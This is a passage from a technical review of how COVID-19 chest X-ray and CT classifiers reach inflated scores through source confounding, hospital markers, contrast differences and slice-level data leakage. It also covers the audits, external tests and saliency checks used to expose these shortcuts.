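One of the two remedies Maguolo and Nanni tried was to keep each contributing doctor's images in the same fold, which is stricter than keeping each patient's images together. In the second experiment, both splits gave AUCs of 0.68 and 0.62 for the first two control collections. For the child X-rays, one split gave 0.36 and the other 0.42. The stricter split was no better, probably because it separates only the COVID-19 images from one another, while the controls still come from other collections. The records of who uploaded each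 image were also incomplete.

The other remedy was to make the images look more alike. CheXpert images have visibly stronger contrast, so the team applied a standard procedure that evens out the grey levels in each small region. They also trimmed the top and bottom, because an image's proportions might reveal which collection it came from. The AUCs changed little, as the last column of the table shows. AlexNet did place fewer Cohen images correctly, 59 instead of 88. But the team changed the contrast, the trimming and the size of the square together, so the effect of each is unknown.

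They concluded that a fair test might be very hard to build from these four collections. They suggested looking for controls that resemble the Cohen images more closely, or merging a very large number of collections.

### Cutting out the lungs

A more drastic remedy is to remove everything except the lungs before training. A program outlines the lungs, a step called segmentation, and then blacks out the rest of the X-ray. Maguolo and Nanni did the reverse, blacking out the lungs.

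In *Artificial Intelligence applied to chest X-Ray images*, Arias-Londoño, Gómez-García and colleagues (2020) used about 79,500 X-rays, 8,573 of them from COVID-19 patients. They trained a modified COVID-Net three times, once on whole images, once on images cropped to a square around the lungs, and once on the lungs alone.

| Training images | Sensitivity to COVID-19 | Positive predictive value for COVID-19 |
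|---|---|---|
| Whole | 94.4% | 91.7% |
| Cropped around the lungs | 81.4% | 81.6% |
| Lungs alone | 78.7% | 78.5% |

The reported overall accuracy does not show this fall, as it is 91.7% for whole images and 91.5% for the lungs alone. But the whole-image network correctly classified more than 94% of the images in each of the three classes, so its overall accuracy must also have been above 94%. The 91.7% figure is identical to the positive predictive value for COVID-19 and looks like a copying error.

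Heat maps showed that the network trained on whole images relied on the corners of some pictures, where hospitals often stamp text, and on areas around the diaphragm. The network given only the lungs had to rely on them, so Arias-Londoño and colleagues consider its lower score worth accepting. They expect it to generalise better, but they did not test it on images from outside the training collections.

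Arias-Londoño and colleagues took their COVID-19 images from three Spanish sources and nearly all their controls from American and Chinese ones. Differences between these sources in contrast, sharpness and the patient's position remain visible within the lungs. When shown only the lungs, the network detected 84% of the COVID-19 cases X-rayed from front to back, the usual method for patients in bed, but only 65% of those X-rayed from back to front. The researchers attribute this to having few COVID-19 images taken from back to front, but a network that partly used the signs of a bedside X-ray as evidence of COVID-19 would produce the same pattern.

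Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of lung segmentation on the diagnosis and explanation of COVID-19*, trained three standard networks to tell Cohen images from those of the RSNA competition set, first on whole X-rays and then on the lungs alone. They used the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into one figure between 0 and 1. For one of the networks, VGG16, the average F1 for the two collections fell from 0.93 on whole X-rays to 0.78 on the lungs alone. Always answering "RSNA" would have given about 0.42, so the network could still recognise the source fairly well. In a separate task, detecting COVID-19, the same kind of network's F1 fell from 0.94 to 0.83.

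The 0.78 is hard to interpret, as Teixeira and colleagues acknowledge, because most of their COVID-19 images came from the Cohen collection and most of the normal ones from RSNA. A network that had learned to recognise COVID-19 in the lungs could use the diagnosis to guess the source. Segmentation reduces source confounding, but this test cannot measure by how much, and segmentation does not fix a dataset in which each class comes from its own source.

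### Checking a dataset before training

All these tests require training a network on the images. It takes less work to check whether information recorded about the images, such as the hospital or the year, predicts the label, and whether the images reveal that information.

ICT Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes G-AUDIT, a program developed at Johns Hopkins University with the US Food and Drug Administration to detect bias in medical datasets. One example is a set of skin photographs from a cancer clinic and a general clinic. The clinics used different cameras, and the cancer clinic often put a ruler in the picture, so a network could learn to associate rulers with cancer. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents the method, and *Data AUDIT* (2023) describes an earlier form of it.

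G-AUDIT gives each recorded attribute two scores. The first, utility, is the amount of information the attribute gives about the label:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label Y, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute A is known. After rescaling, the first score is 0 if the attribute is useless for guessing the label and 1 if it determines the label. The second score, detectability, measures how well a network can identify the attribute from the image. An attribute is a likely shortcut when both scores are high.

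On 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, the attributes with the highest combined scores were the year of collection and the height and width of the image. Their utility was about 0.05 and their detectability was between 0.86 and 0.89, even though the team had resized all the pictures to the same dimensions. Image size is probably a proxy for the camera or the clinic. To test how much a utility of 0.05 could reduce performance, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark that agreed with the diagnosis to a chosen degree, trained a classifier, and tested it on images where the mark pointed to the wrong diagnosis. At a utility of 0.05, the AUC dropped by about 0.2. This is a worst case, since real photographs would rarely all carry a misleading mark.

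G-AUDIT also deals with the ambiguity in the segmentation result. A network might identify the source by recognising the disease, so Drenkow and colleagues train a separate network for each diagnosis to predict the attribute. This works only if each source contains both sick and healthy people. The merged COVID-19 sets often would not meet that condition, but the utility of the source would already be close to 1, which is warning enough. Drenkow and colleagues did not test G-AUDIT on chest X-rays. It can check only recorded attributes, and a person with medical knowledge still has to decide whether a flagged attribute is a flaw or, like a real symptom, a legitimate clue.

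Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026), in *Label leakage through file headers*, used even simpler checks on six public mammography datasets. Their first check used only each image's width and height and two quantities calculated from them, read from the file without opening the picture. They had written down an AUC of 0.60 as the point at which to stop and investigate. On a Saudi dataset, KAU-BCMD, the dimensions alone separated suspicious from normal mammograms with an AUC of 0.979 in the public copy and 1.000 in the team's own copy, because no image size occurred in both classes. Even after every image was resized to 224 by 224 pixels, as in most training procedures, four crude measures of texture, such as sharpness and contrast, still gave an AUC of 0.847.

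In a Chinese dataset, CMMD, all the images have the same dimensions, so dimensions could not predict malignancy. But CMMD has two parts, one with 51% malignant cases and the other with 98%, and which part an image came from predicted malignancy with an AUC of 0.775. This is a milder form of the confounding in the COVID-19 sets. In a third dataset, CBIS-DDSM, the dimensions predicted malignancy with an average AUC of 0.654 over 20 random splits, but the team decided to judge by that average only after seeing the results. On the dataset's official splits, the AUC exceeded the limit, at 0.618, only when images of masses and calcifications were combined. The other three datasets passed the one or two checks that the team ran on them.

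Toufah and colleagues then kept only the balanced part of CMMD, which passed the checks on dimensions and texture. They later added a check on the patient's serial number, which predicted malignancy with an AUC of 0.993 because patients with the same diagnosis are listed in long runs. They warn that passing such checks does not prove a dataset is sound. All three work for a company that develops mammography software, and two have applied for a patent on this kind of check, so they have an interest in its usefulness. A network that receives only pixels cannot read the serial number, and the team did not examine whether the images vary with it. They also did not measure how much any of these leaks raises an ordinary classifier's score.

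## X-ray models tested on images from other hospitals

One way to find out how much such leaks raise a network's score is to test it on images from other hospitals, where the leaks may be missing or may suggest the wrong diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) did this in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using the kind of classifier that many early papers described. They trained their own networks because researchers usually distribute instructions for building a model and not the trained model, as DeGrave explains in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. Their results therefore concern close copies of the published models.

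Their main network, a DenseNet-121 pre-trained on ImageNet, predicted COVID-19 and the 14 ChestX-ray14 findings at the same time. The team kept all of a patient's X-rays on the same side of the split.

### Two datasets and four scores

The team modeled Dataset I on the early studies. Its 312 COVID-19 X-rays and 96 of its negatives come from the Cohen collection. The other 112,120 negatives come from ChestX-ray14, which holds images from a single American hospital. Dataset II combines 1,596 X-rays of infected patients from BIMCV-COVID-19+ with 96,270 negatives from PadChest, both from the Valencia region of Spain. The team expected a dataset from one region to contain fewer shortcuts.

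They trained five networks on each dataset, with a new random split each time, and tested every network on held-out images from both datasets.

| Training data | Internal AUC | External AUC | External test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 0.992 | 0.76 | Dataset II |
| Dataset II | 0.995 | 0.70 | Dataset I |

The external scores varied more from run to run, with standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.05. A test on Dataset I contains only about 31 COVID-19 X-rays, because the team held back a tenth of the Cohen images for testing. That small sample cannot explain a fall from 0.995 to 0.70.

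Allen School (2021), the account by the university's computer science school, reports that accuracy halved, but this is true only of the part of the AUC above 0.5. That part fell from 0.492 to 0.26 (47%) for networks trained on Dataset I and from 0.495 to 0.20 (60%) for those trained on Dataset II.

A program that only recognised each image's source would get about the same internal scores. If it called every Cohen image COVID-19 and every ChestX-ray14 image negative, its AUC on all of Dataset I would be 0.9996. Labelling by source would give an AUC of exactly 1 on Dataset II.

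### Why one region was not enough

Dataset II has the same complete source confounding as Dataset I, a situation Janizek calls worst-case confounding. Of its two sources, PadChest comes from a single hospital and BIMCV-COVID-19+ from several. They also cover different years, and equipment and practices may have changed between them.

The supplement to the paper, reprinted in DeGrave's doctoral thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), gives the make-up of the four collections.

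| | Cohen (I, mostly positive) | ChestX-ray14 (I, negative) | BIMCV-COVID-19+ (II, positive) | PadChest (II, negative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rayed from front to back | 26.0% | 40.0% | 58.1% | 4.7% |
| Women | 35.8% | 43.5% | 43.2% | 50.9% |
| Mean age | 57.0 | 46.9 | 61.2 | 65.5 |

The direction of the X-ray beam was a strong clue to COVID-19 in Dataset II. A rule that labeled every front-to-back X-ray as COVID-19 would have an AUC of about 0.77 there, but about 0.43 on Dataset I, where front-to-back images are more common among the negatives. Infected patients are ten years older than the others in Dataset I but four years younger in Dataset II. A network that learned to rely on beam direction or age in one dataset would perform worse on the other because of it.

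One popular remedy, unsupervised domain adaptation, trains a network to ignore which source an image comes from. It cannot work when the images with and without COVID-19 come from different sources, because a network that ignored the source would also have to ignore the diagnosis.

The 2020 preprint by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee used only these two datasets. The team later added Dataset III, which pairs BIMCV-COVID-19+ with BIMCV-COVID-19−, a set of 3,086 negatives from the same hospitals and months. Dataset III has about a twentieth as many images as Dataset II. Networks trained on it had an AUC of 0.79 on their own held-out images and 0.80 on Dataset I, where the networks trained on Dataset II had an AUC of 0.70. The generalization gap nearly disappeared, mainly because the internal score was so much lower. The smaller training set may account for some of that drop, but it cannot explain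 why the external score rose.

An AUC of about 0.8 may be near the limit for X-rays when the positive labels come from swab tests. Tartaglione and colleagues cite a sensitivity of 69% for X-rays. At that sensitivity, a network that ranked all the patients with visible infections above every uninfected patient, and ranked the other 31% of infected patients at random, would have an AUC of 0.69 + 0.31 × 0.5 = 0.845. A higher AUC is possible because a network may see signs that radiologists miss. Still, Dataset II also took its positive labels from laboratory tests, so an internal score of 0.995 on it should have aroused suspicion even before external testing.

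### Other explanations for the drop

A network with too many weights might learn accidental patterns more easily than a small one. DeGrave and colleagues tested two simpler models: AlexNet, and a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) on 1,024 features from a network trained only on ordinary photographs. Neither model did better than DenseNet-121, with external AUCs ranging from 0.49 to 0.70. In one case the gap between internal and external AUC was narrower, but only because the internal AUC was low (0.75).

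Changing the architecture did not help much either. The team trained COVID-Net and two other networks that earlier researchers had designed or adapted for COVID-19, along with several general-purpose ones. Internal AUCs ranged from 0.95 to 0.999 and external ones from 0.57 to 0.80. CV19-Net, which averages twenty DenseNet-121 networks, had the best external AUC at 0.80, but a single DenseNet-121 with the same image augmentation reached 0.79. In Physics World, Janizek says that new architectures had a limited effect and better data a sizable one.

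The gap also remained when the network predicted only COVID-19, without the 14 other findings. The external AUCs were 0.74 and 0.62, compared with 0.76 and 0.70 for the original scheme.

A more serious rival explanation is that "positive" means different things in the two datasets. Most of the Cohen images come from scientific articles and probably show clear disease, while a patient in the Valencia collection may have a positive swab and normal-looking lungs. A network could then learn real signs of COVID-19 from one dataset and still fail on the other. To test this, DeGrave and colleagues trained new networks on Dataset II, counting a Valencia X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted definite or possible COVID-19. The internal AUC was 0.973. The external AUC was 0.74, well within the run-to-run variation of the earlier 0.70.

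This rules out the explanation for networks trained on Dataset II. The published test does not settle the question for networks trained on Dataset I, which were shown the Valencia patients with normal-looking lungs only at test time. No network could have recognised those patients by their lungs. By the calculation above, a perfect reader of visible signs might reach only about 0.85 on them. Part of the fall from 0.992 to 0.76 may therefore come from a harder task rather than from shortcuts.

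### Saliency maps

To find out what the networks relied on, the team first made saliency maps, which colour each pixel by its contribution to the output. They used a method called Expected Gradients. It compares the X-ray x with a reference image x′, here a randomly chosen negative from the training data. It blends the two in a random proportion α, measures how fast the output f changes with pixel i at that blend, and multiplies the result by the difference between the two images at that pixel. The average over many references and proportions is the pixel's importance:

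φᵢ(x) = average over x′ and α of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

Suppose the output always rises by 2 for each unit of brightness at some pixel, and the pixel's brightness is 0.9 in the X-ray and averages 0.4 in the references. Its importance is then 2 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 1.

Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted places where radiologists do not normally look for COVID-19: the letters radiographers use to mark the left or right side, arrows that authors had drawn on published images, the edges and corners, the outline of the heart, or the diaphragm. The map for one infected patient's X-ray highlighted only the diaphragm.

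Because such maps can be wrong, the researchers tested theirs on 100 X-rays that the network had called negative. Replacing the tenth of the pixels that the maps marked as most important with those of an average COVID-19 image changed the output more than replacing the same number of random pixels, so the maps did find pixels that mattered to the network.

### Images rewritten by a generative network

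The second method, CycleGAN, is used to find whatever distinguishes the two classes, anywhere in the image. One generator network turns negative X-rays into positive-looking ones, and another does the reverse. Two discriminator networks learn to tell generated images from real ones, while the generators learn to produce images that the discriminators classify as real. Training also penalizes differences between an original X-ray and the version converted to the other class and back, which discourages changes the conversion doesn't need.

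The generators made the lungs cloudier to produce "COVID-19" and clearer to remove it, which makes medical sense. They also added or removed the side markers and changed the brightness at the edges of the image. When DeGrave and colleagues gave the converted X-rays to the original classifiers, the AUC fell from above 0.99 to 0.14 on one dataset and 0.11 on the other, so the classifiers usually assigned a converted image to its new class. The generators must therefore have changed most of the features the classifiers use. Because the lungs and the markers changed together, this test cannot show how much each contributed.

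### Swapping markers and moving shoulders

To separate the two, the team swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray. In other negative images, they copied the shoulders and collarbones to the top corners, where these tend to appear in positive images. They report the network's output as log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability of COVID-19.

| Edit | Log odds before | Log odds after | Probability before | Probability after |
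|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive X-ray with the negative's marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| Negative X-ray with the positive's marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | 1 in a million | 50% |
| Negative X-ray with shoulders moved up | −11.24 | −4.77 | 1 in 76,000 | 0.8% |
| Another negative with shoulders moved up | −8.75 | −3.33 | 1 in 6,300 | 3.5% |

(For the first shoulder edit the paper gives a change of 6.57, though the outputs printed beside the images differ by 6.47.)

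As a control, the researchers made each edit 1,000 times with random patches of the same size. None of the random patches lowered the positive X-ray's output as much as the marker did. For the negative X-ray, four of the 1,000 raised the output more than the marker did.

The marker, a letter in the corner of the image, moved the prediction for one X-ray from a confident negative to about 50%. The other three images would have kept their diagnosis at a 50% threshold, so these edits do not show that a marker or a shoulder usually determines the diagnosis. However, they shifted the log odds by 5 to 14 units, enough to change how patients rank against one another and therefore the AUC. The preprint reported only single examples. The later version repeats each edit on 20 randomly chosen X-rays, and in all of them the targeted edit had a larger effect than the average random one.

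To remove the markers, the team cropped every X-ray to its central 75% and trained again, but scores on X-rays from other hospitals did not improve. They conclude that the images contain many overlapping shortcuts, so a network that can't use one uses another. The result is also consistent with the markers affecting the network's output but contributing little to the drop in performance at a new hospital.

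### Shortcuts that carry over to the new hospital

A fall in the external score is evidence that a model uses shortcuts, but a model can use shortcuts and still score well externally. DeGrave and colleagues give the patient's sex as an example. In both datasets, the infected group contains more men than the uninfected group. The same kind of network, trained to predict sex from an X-ray, did so at a new hospital with an AUC of at least 0.949. A COVID-19 classifier could therefore raise its score by treating men as more likely to be infected, and this would still work when the classifier was moved from Dataset I to Dataset II. It would not help a doctor, who already knows the patient's sex.

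Sex explains little of the external AUCs of 0.70 and 0.76. Given the shares of women in the table above, a rule that calls every man infected would have an AUC of about 0.54 on either dataset. The patient's position may matter more, since the shoulders are higher in the positive images of both datasets. However, one such feature is enough for the argument to hold, and nobody can list all the candidates in advance.

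External validation is therefore necessary but not sufficient. The team concludes that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19, because half of it disappeared at the new hospital and some of the rest must come from shortcuts that carry over. That calculation is shaky because a shortcut that reverses, as the direction of the beam does, lowers the external score below what the networks would get from the lungs alone. The real signal could therefore be larger than the surviving half. The external tests also share a flaw with the training data, since each class comes from its own collection, and differences between collections can raise or lower the score.

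A better external test uses infected and uninfected patients from the same hospitals and the same months. The first authors similarly advised in Physics World that every institution contributing training data to a study should supply images from both groups.

### How far to trust a saliency map

Because scores on external images can be misleading, DeGrave and colleagues call explainability tools a prerequisite for using such a model in a clinic. DeGrave told the Allen School in 2021 that the models they had studied were probably used rarely or never in clinics, but his thesis mentions later reports of similar systems in testing or in full use.

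Critics often object that a saliency map describes one decision on one image, and at best a network's behaviour on one dataset. *ExSum* (2022) points out that people generalise anyway. If a map highlights a hospital's watermark on a COVID-19 X-ray, they conclude that the network uses the watermark wherever it occurs. People can draw equally broad conclusions from reassuring maps. Several COVID-19 teams published one to three maps and reported no shortcut, and the COVID-Net article shows three. Janizek says a model may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that "Problems only become clear once you look at many images." Janizek's team proposes examining a large random sample, though they admit that this takes a lot of work and medical knowledge.

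A larger sample does not help if plausible saliency maps and good performance are only loosely related. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested this relationship on a deliberately confounded dataset. They trained networks to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from PadChest and the NIH, with 90% of the patients with the condition in the training set taken from PadChest and the proportions reversed in the test set. The AUC was 0.70, compared with 0.93 when both sources supplied each class equally. They then tried training methods that discourage a network from using the edges of the image, and measured how much each map overlapped the central region, on a scale from 0 to 1. One method raised the overlap from 0.33 to 0.58 but the AUC only to 0.73. Another, which scrambled the edges of the training images, raised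 the AUC to 0.77 with an overlap of 0.38.

In a second task, detecting pneumonia, Viviano and colleagues artificially linked the diagnosis to the direction of the X-ray beam. One method raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while the overlap between the saliency map and the "right" region fell from 0.05 to 0.02. They now doubt that saliency maps can diagnose this kind of failure. They acknowledge that their datasets were small and the artificial links extreme. In the heart task, the "right" region was only a large circle, a rough approximation of where a doctor would look.

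The method of drawing the saliency map matters too. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) tested eight techniques, and each failed at least one criterion. On one dataset, five of the eight failed a check of whether the map changes when random weights replace the network's own. DeGrave and colleagues reasonably reply to studies in which maps miss the disease that such a map may still be faithful, because the network may not be using the disease. Their pixel-replacement check supports this explanation for their own networks.

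Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested the objection most directly in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained two networks on ChestX-ray14 to detect general chest findings, not COVID-19, and tested them on held-out NIH images and on images from hospitals in Stanford and Hanoi. They measured the plausibility of each saliency map by how strongly it concentrated on the chest. False alarms had maps about as plausible as those of correct alarms. For their DenseNet-121, map plausibility separated correct from false alarms with an AUC of 0.48 at the NIH, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi. After adjusting for the network's confidence, more plausible maps were associated with slightly more errors at the NIH but fewer in Hanoi, so a warning system tuned at the NIH worked worse in Hanoi with the maps than without them. The network's confidence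 was a better guide to errors than the maps at all three sites.

Chapagai and colleagues asked whether a saliency map can expose a single wrong answer, whereas DeGrave and colleagues used many maps to look for features the network regularly relied on. The first study's result therefore does not undo the finding about markers, but it does mean that a map that shows nothing suspicious offers very little reassurance. A map that highlights a letter in the corner raises a definite suspicion, which researchers can test by editing the image. Editing gives stronger evidence because it shows how a change to the image affects the network's output, although it too covers only the images and features that somebody thought to edit.

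Later work also uses edited X-rays for training. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a program that adds a chosen finding to a real X-ray. Training on both edited and real X-rays raised the AUC on two collections by 3% to 19% and removed most of the shortcuts the team tested for. The network still predicted pneumonia too often when the program had added a lung mass.

### Contrast and sharpness

Contrast and sharpness, which depend on the machine, its settings and the manufacturer's software, are harder to spot than markers or shoulders. As with COVID-Net's audit, a map centred on the lungs cannot rule out that a network relies on them. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) describes a related experiment by Boland and colleagues, who trained networks on altered images and attached small classifiers to successive layers. Noise spread evenly over the picture became detectable in the early layers,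 while a red square became detectable only in later ones.

Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, test for contrast and sharpness shortcuts before training a COVID-19 classifier. They randomly split 46,894 normal X-rays from a Boston hospital into two halves and altered either the contrast or the sharpness of one half. A network trained to tell the halves apart, which they call a shortcut detective, can learn only that alteration, since no image shows disease.

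The team tested each shortcut detector on X-rays from Henry Ford Health in Detroit, where infected and uninfected patients came from the same hospitals and the same months. On the unaltered images, a detector should have an AUC near 0.5, and the results ranged from 0.47 to 0.56. When the team added the shortcut to one class, each detector separated the classes perfectly, as it should.

On COVIDx, the sharpness detective separated the COVID-19 X-rays from the others with an AUC of 0.84, and the contrast detective did so with an AUC of 0.81. Neither was trained to recognize COVID-19, yet they scored as high as the networks trained on Dataset III. On three collections that medical institutions assembled, the detectives' AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. Zhang and colleagues call these three collections free of such shortcuts. This is a slight overstatement, because the contrast detective's AUC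 on the Valencia collection was 0.56, with a confidence interval that excludes 0.5.

They then trained one COVID-19 classifier on COVIDx and another on the Henry Ford images, two sets of similar size, and tested both elsewhere.

| Training data | Internal AUC | University of Wisconsin | Valencia region | MIDRC (several US institutions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
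| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The classifier with the perfect internal score performed far worse at all three outside sites, and the Henry Ford figures are close to the 0.79 and 0.80 from Dataset III. This does not prove that the COVIDx classifier used contrast or sharpness, because COVIDx contains other shortcuts. Some of the contrast difference could also come from the disease itself, since severe pneumonia clouds the lungs and COVIDx may contain more severe cases than the Henry Ford set used in the exams.

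Zhang and colleagues also tested the detectors on a mixture of real X-rays and X-rays generated by a program called RoentGen. The contrast detector had an AUC of 0.05, equivalent to 0.95 with the labels reversed, so it separated the two kinds well. The generated images look convincing to the eye, but a classifier trained on such a mixture could learn the difference in contrast as a new shortcut.

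## CT slices from the same patient in training and test data

CT scans give a network another way to score well without detecting the disease. X-ray collections usually hold one or two pictures of each patient, but a CT scan consists of dozens or hundreds of slices. In a slice-level split, a team shuffles all the slices and holds some back for testing, so slices from the same patient end up in both the training and test sets. In a patient-level split, the team shuffles the patients and keeps all of each patient's slices in one set.

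### Why neighbouring slices are near-copies

The CT scans that Parsarad and colleagues collected in Isfahan, Iran, have about 260 slices per person. A chest is roughly 30 centimetres tall, so the slices lie about a millimetre apart. Neighbouring slices show the same ribs, the same blood vessels and, if the patient is ill, the same cloudy patch. They also come from the same machine at the same settings, and they usually have the same label. A network trained on one slice can label its neighbour in the test set correctly because the two look alike, even if the network has not learned what COVID-19 looks like.

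Parsarad and colleagues showed this with t-SNE, a method that places images on a flat map so that similar ones lie close together. The slices of ten randomly chosen people formed ten separate clusters, but on a second map, coloured by diagnosis, slices from infected and healthy people were hard to tell apart.

### The São Paulo slices under a random split

The SARS-CoV-2 CT-scan dataset from São Paulo has about 21 slices for each of its 120 patients. Suppose a team puts a random 15% of the slices in the test set and the other 85% in the training set. For a test slice from a patient with n slices, the chance that none of that patient's other slices is in the training set is about

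0.15^(n − 1)

With 21 slices, that chance is about 3 in 100 quadrillion. For a patient with only three slices, it is about 2%. For each test slice, an average of 17 of the same patient's other 20 slices are in the training set. About 116 of the 120 patients have at least one slice in the test set, and practically all of them also have slices in the training set. A patient-level split of the same proportions would leave 18 patients for testing, with none of their slices used in training. The larger release of the data, listed by Lancaster University as *covid_ctscan.zip* (2020), has 4,173 slices from 210 patients, or about 20 each, so a random split would have the same effect.

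Soares and colleagues tested a classifier called xDNN on these slices. It is unusually vulnerable to the problem because it gives a new image the class of the training image it most resembles, chosen from a set of representative "prototypes". To compare images, it converts each one into 4,096 numbers with VGG-16. After a slice-level split, the closest prototype can be another slice from the same patient. xDNN's accuracy of 97.38% corresponds to 483 correct answers on 496 test slices.

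In *COVID-19 detection in CT images with deep learning* (2020), Silva, Luz and colleagues measured how much of such a score depends on how the data are split between training and testing. They trained an EfficientNet-family network on the São Paulo slices and tested it by five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set. They also tried combining the answers for all of a patient's slices into one diagnosis by voting.

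| Split | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slice-level | 98.5% ± 0.4 | 98.6% ± 0.6 | 98.4% ± 0.6 |
| Patient-level, each slice judged alone | 86.6% ± 10.1 | 94.8% ± 4.5 | 79.7% ± 20.9 |
| Patient-level, slices vote | 89.6% ± 5.1 | 92.0% ± 10.0 | 77.5% ± 23.3 |

Accuracy fell by about 12 points when the data were split by patient instead of by slice. The network still found most of the infected patients, but about a fifth of its positive results were false, up from less than 2%. The score also varied by ten points or more depending on which 24 patients, a fifth of the total, were in the test fold. The slice-level test hid this variation because every fold contained slices from nearly every patient.

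### Random labels on brain scans

A fall in accuracy does not prove that the network was recognising patients in the slice-level test. Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, tested for this directly using MRI, which, like CT, produces a stack of slices. They took brain scans of 100 people with Alzheimer's disease and 100 healthy people, and gave all of each person's slices the same randomly chosen label, "patient" or "healthy", so that the labels were unrelated to disease. They then trained three networks on these slices.

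These labels are unrelated to the brains, so no network can do better than about 50% on people who were not in the training data. But all slices from one person share a label, so a network that recognises the person can give the label it learned for them in training. Any accuracy well above 50% therefore measures only how well the network does this.

| Data | Accuracy, slice-level split | Accuracy, patient-level split |
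|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's, 200 people, real labels | 94% to 99% | 66% to 69% |
| Same 200 people, random labels | 94% to 96% | 49% to 53% |
| Alzheimer's, 34 people, real labels | 99% | 54% to 57% |
| Parkinson's, 200 people, real labels | 94% to 96% | 47% to 48% |

Under a slice-level split, average accuracy was 94.8% with random labels and 96.7% with real ones. The difference is only about two points, so accuracy measured this way depends very little on whether the scans contain any sign of the disease. Under a patient-level split, the averages were 51% with random labels and 67% with real ones.

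A network normally does worse when it has fewer people to learn from, and the patient-level scores were lower with 34 people than with 200. The slice-level scores were higher, probably because 34 people are easier to tell apart. Early COVID-19 collections were small, which makes high scores on them more doubtful.

Yagis and colleagues also checked a result from Hon and Khan, who had reported 96.25% accuracy on the same 200 people and whose published code used a slice-level split. One of the VGG16 networks that Yagis and colleagues trained reached 97% accuracy with a slice-level split and 66% with a patient-level split. They list nine studies of Alzheimer's disease or milder impairment with clear leakage of this kind, all with accuracies above 90%.

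The measured gap between slice-level and patient-level accuracy may be somewhat too wide. The networks overfitted heavily, with accuracies near 100% on many of the training sets, and Yagis and colleagues acknowledge that more work against overfitting might have raised the patient-level scores. This does not affect the random-label result, since no amount of tuning could raise a patient-level score above chance when the labels are random. The study used brain scans, but the clusters in the Isfahan data suggest that patients can be identified just as readily from chest slices.

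### Nine networks under both splits

The Isfahan dataset has 43,399 slices from 178 people with COVID-19 and 39,767 slices from 156 healthy controls. One radiology centre collected the scans for both groups, so the network can't classify slices by recognising their source collection, as it could in many of the X-ray datasets. Parsarad and colleagues labelled a slice as COVID-19 if it showed ground-glass opacity in either lung.

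They trained nine networks. Two of them, M1-COVID and M2-COVID, are small networks they designed themselves, with three and five convolution layers respectively, followed by fully connected layers. The network based on NASNet came from an earlier COVID-19 study.

| Network | Accuracy, slice-level split | Accuracy, patient-level split |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-Net | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| M1-COVID | 0.99 | 0.58 |
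| M2-COVID | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| NASNet-based | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| VGG16 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| MobileNet | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

The first six networks lost between 22 and 41 points. The other three were near chance under both splits and seem not to have learned the task, so they provide little evidence about leakage. EfficientNetB0 labelled every slice as COVID-19 in one test and none in the other.

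COVID-Net's X-ray design cannot explain its fall, because the same network had 0.99 on slices from the same scans.

The small networks, M1-COVID and M2-COVID, may have done well on the slice-level split because their weights could adjust to individual patients. Parsarad and colleagues trained these networks from scratch, but in VGG16 and ResNet50V2 they froze the layers pre-trained on ImageNet and trained only a new final part. The frozen networks gained less from the leak, though they also differ from the small ones in many other ways.

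Some of the published figures can't be right, because accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity and must lie between them. For M1-COVID on the patient-level split, the reported accuracy is 0.58, which is higher than both the sensitivity (0.40) and the specificity (0.56). ResNet50V2 has the same problem on the slice-level split. The size of the fall between the two splits is therefore uncertain for these two networks, but the pattern holds without them.

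Some models reach accuracies well above 0.6 even with a patient-level split. Of the eleven published COVID-19 models that Parsarad and colleagues compare, nine used slice-level splits and had accuracies from 85% to 99.6%. The other two used patient-level splits. COVID-Net, which uses X-rays, had an accuracy of 93.3%, and a CT model by Ortiz and colleagues had 95%. Parsarad and colleagues attribute these two high accuracies to carefully selected and processed images. COVID-Net's X-rays also had the source confounding described earlier, which a patient-level split does not remove.

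They are less convincing when they infer a leak from a score alone. Because M1-COVID reached 99% accuracy on another public CT dataset after only 15 passes through the data, they concluded that the dataset must have been split by slice. But differences between the sources of its positive and negative images could have produced the same score.

### What a leaky test does to a ranking

COVID-Net came out of an automated design search aimed at detecting COVID-19, while M1-COVID has three convolution layers. Both scored 0.99 on the slice-level split. Almost any network that can memorise the training patients will score near the maximum on this test, so the result doesn't show that either network is excellent or that the specialised design adds nothing, though the latter may be true.

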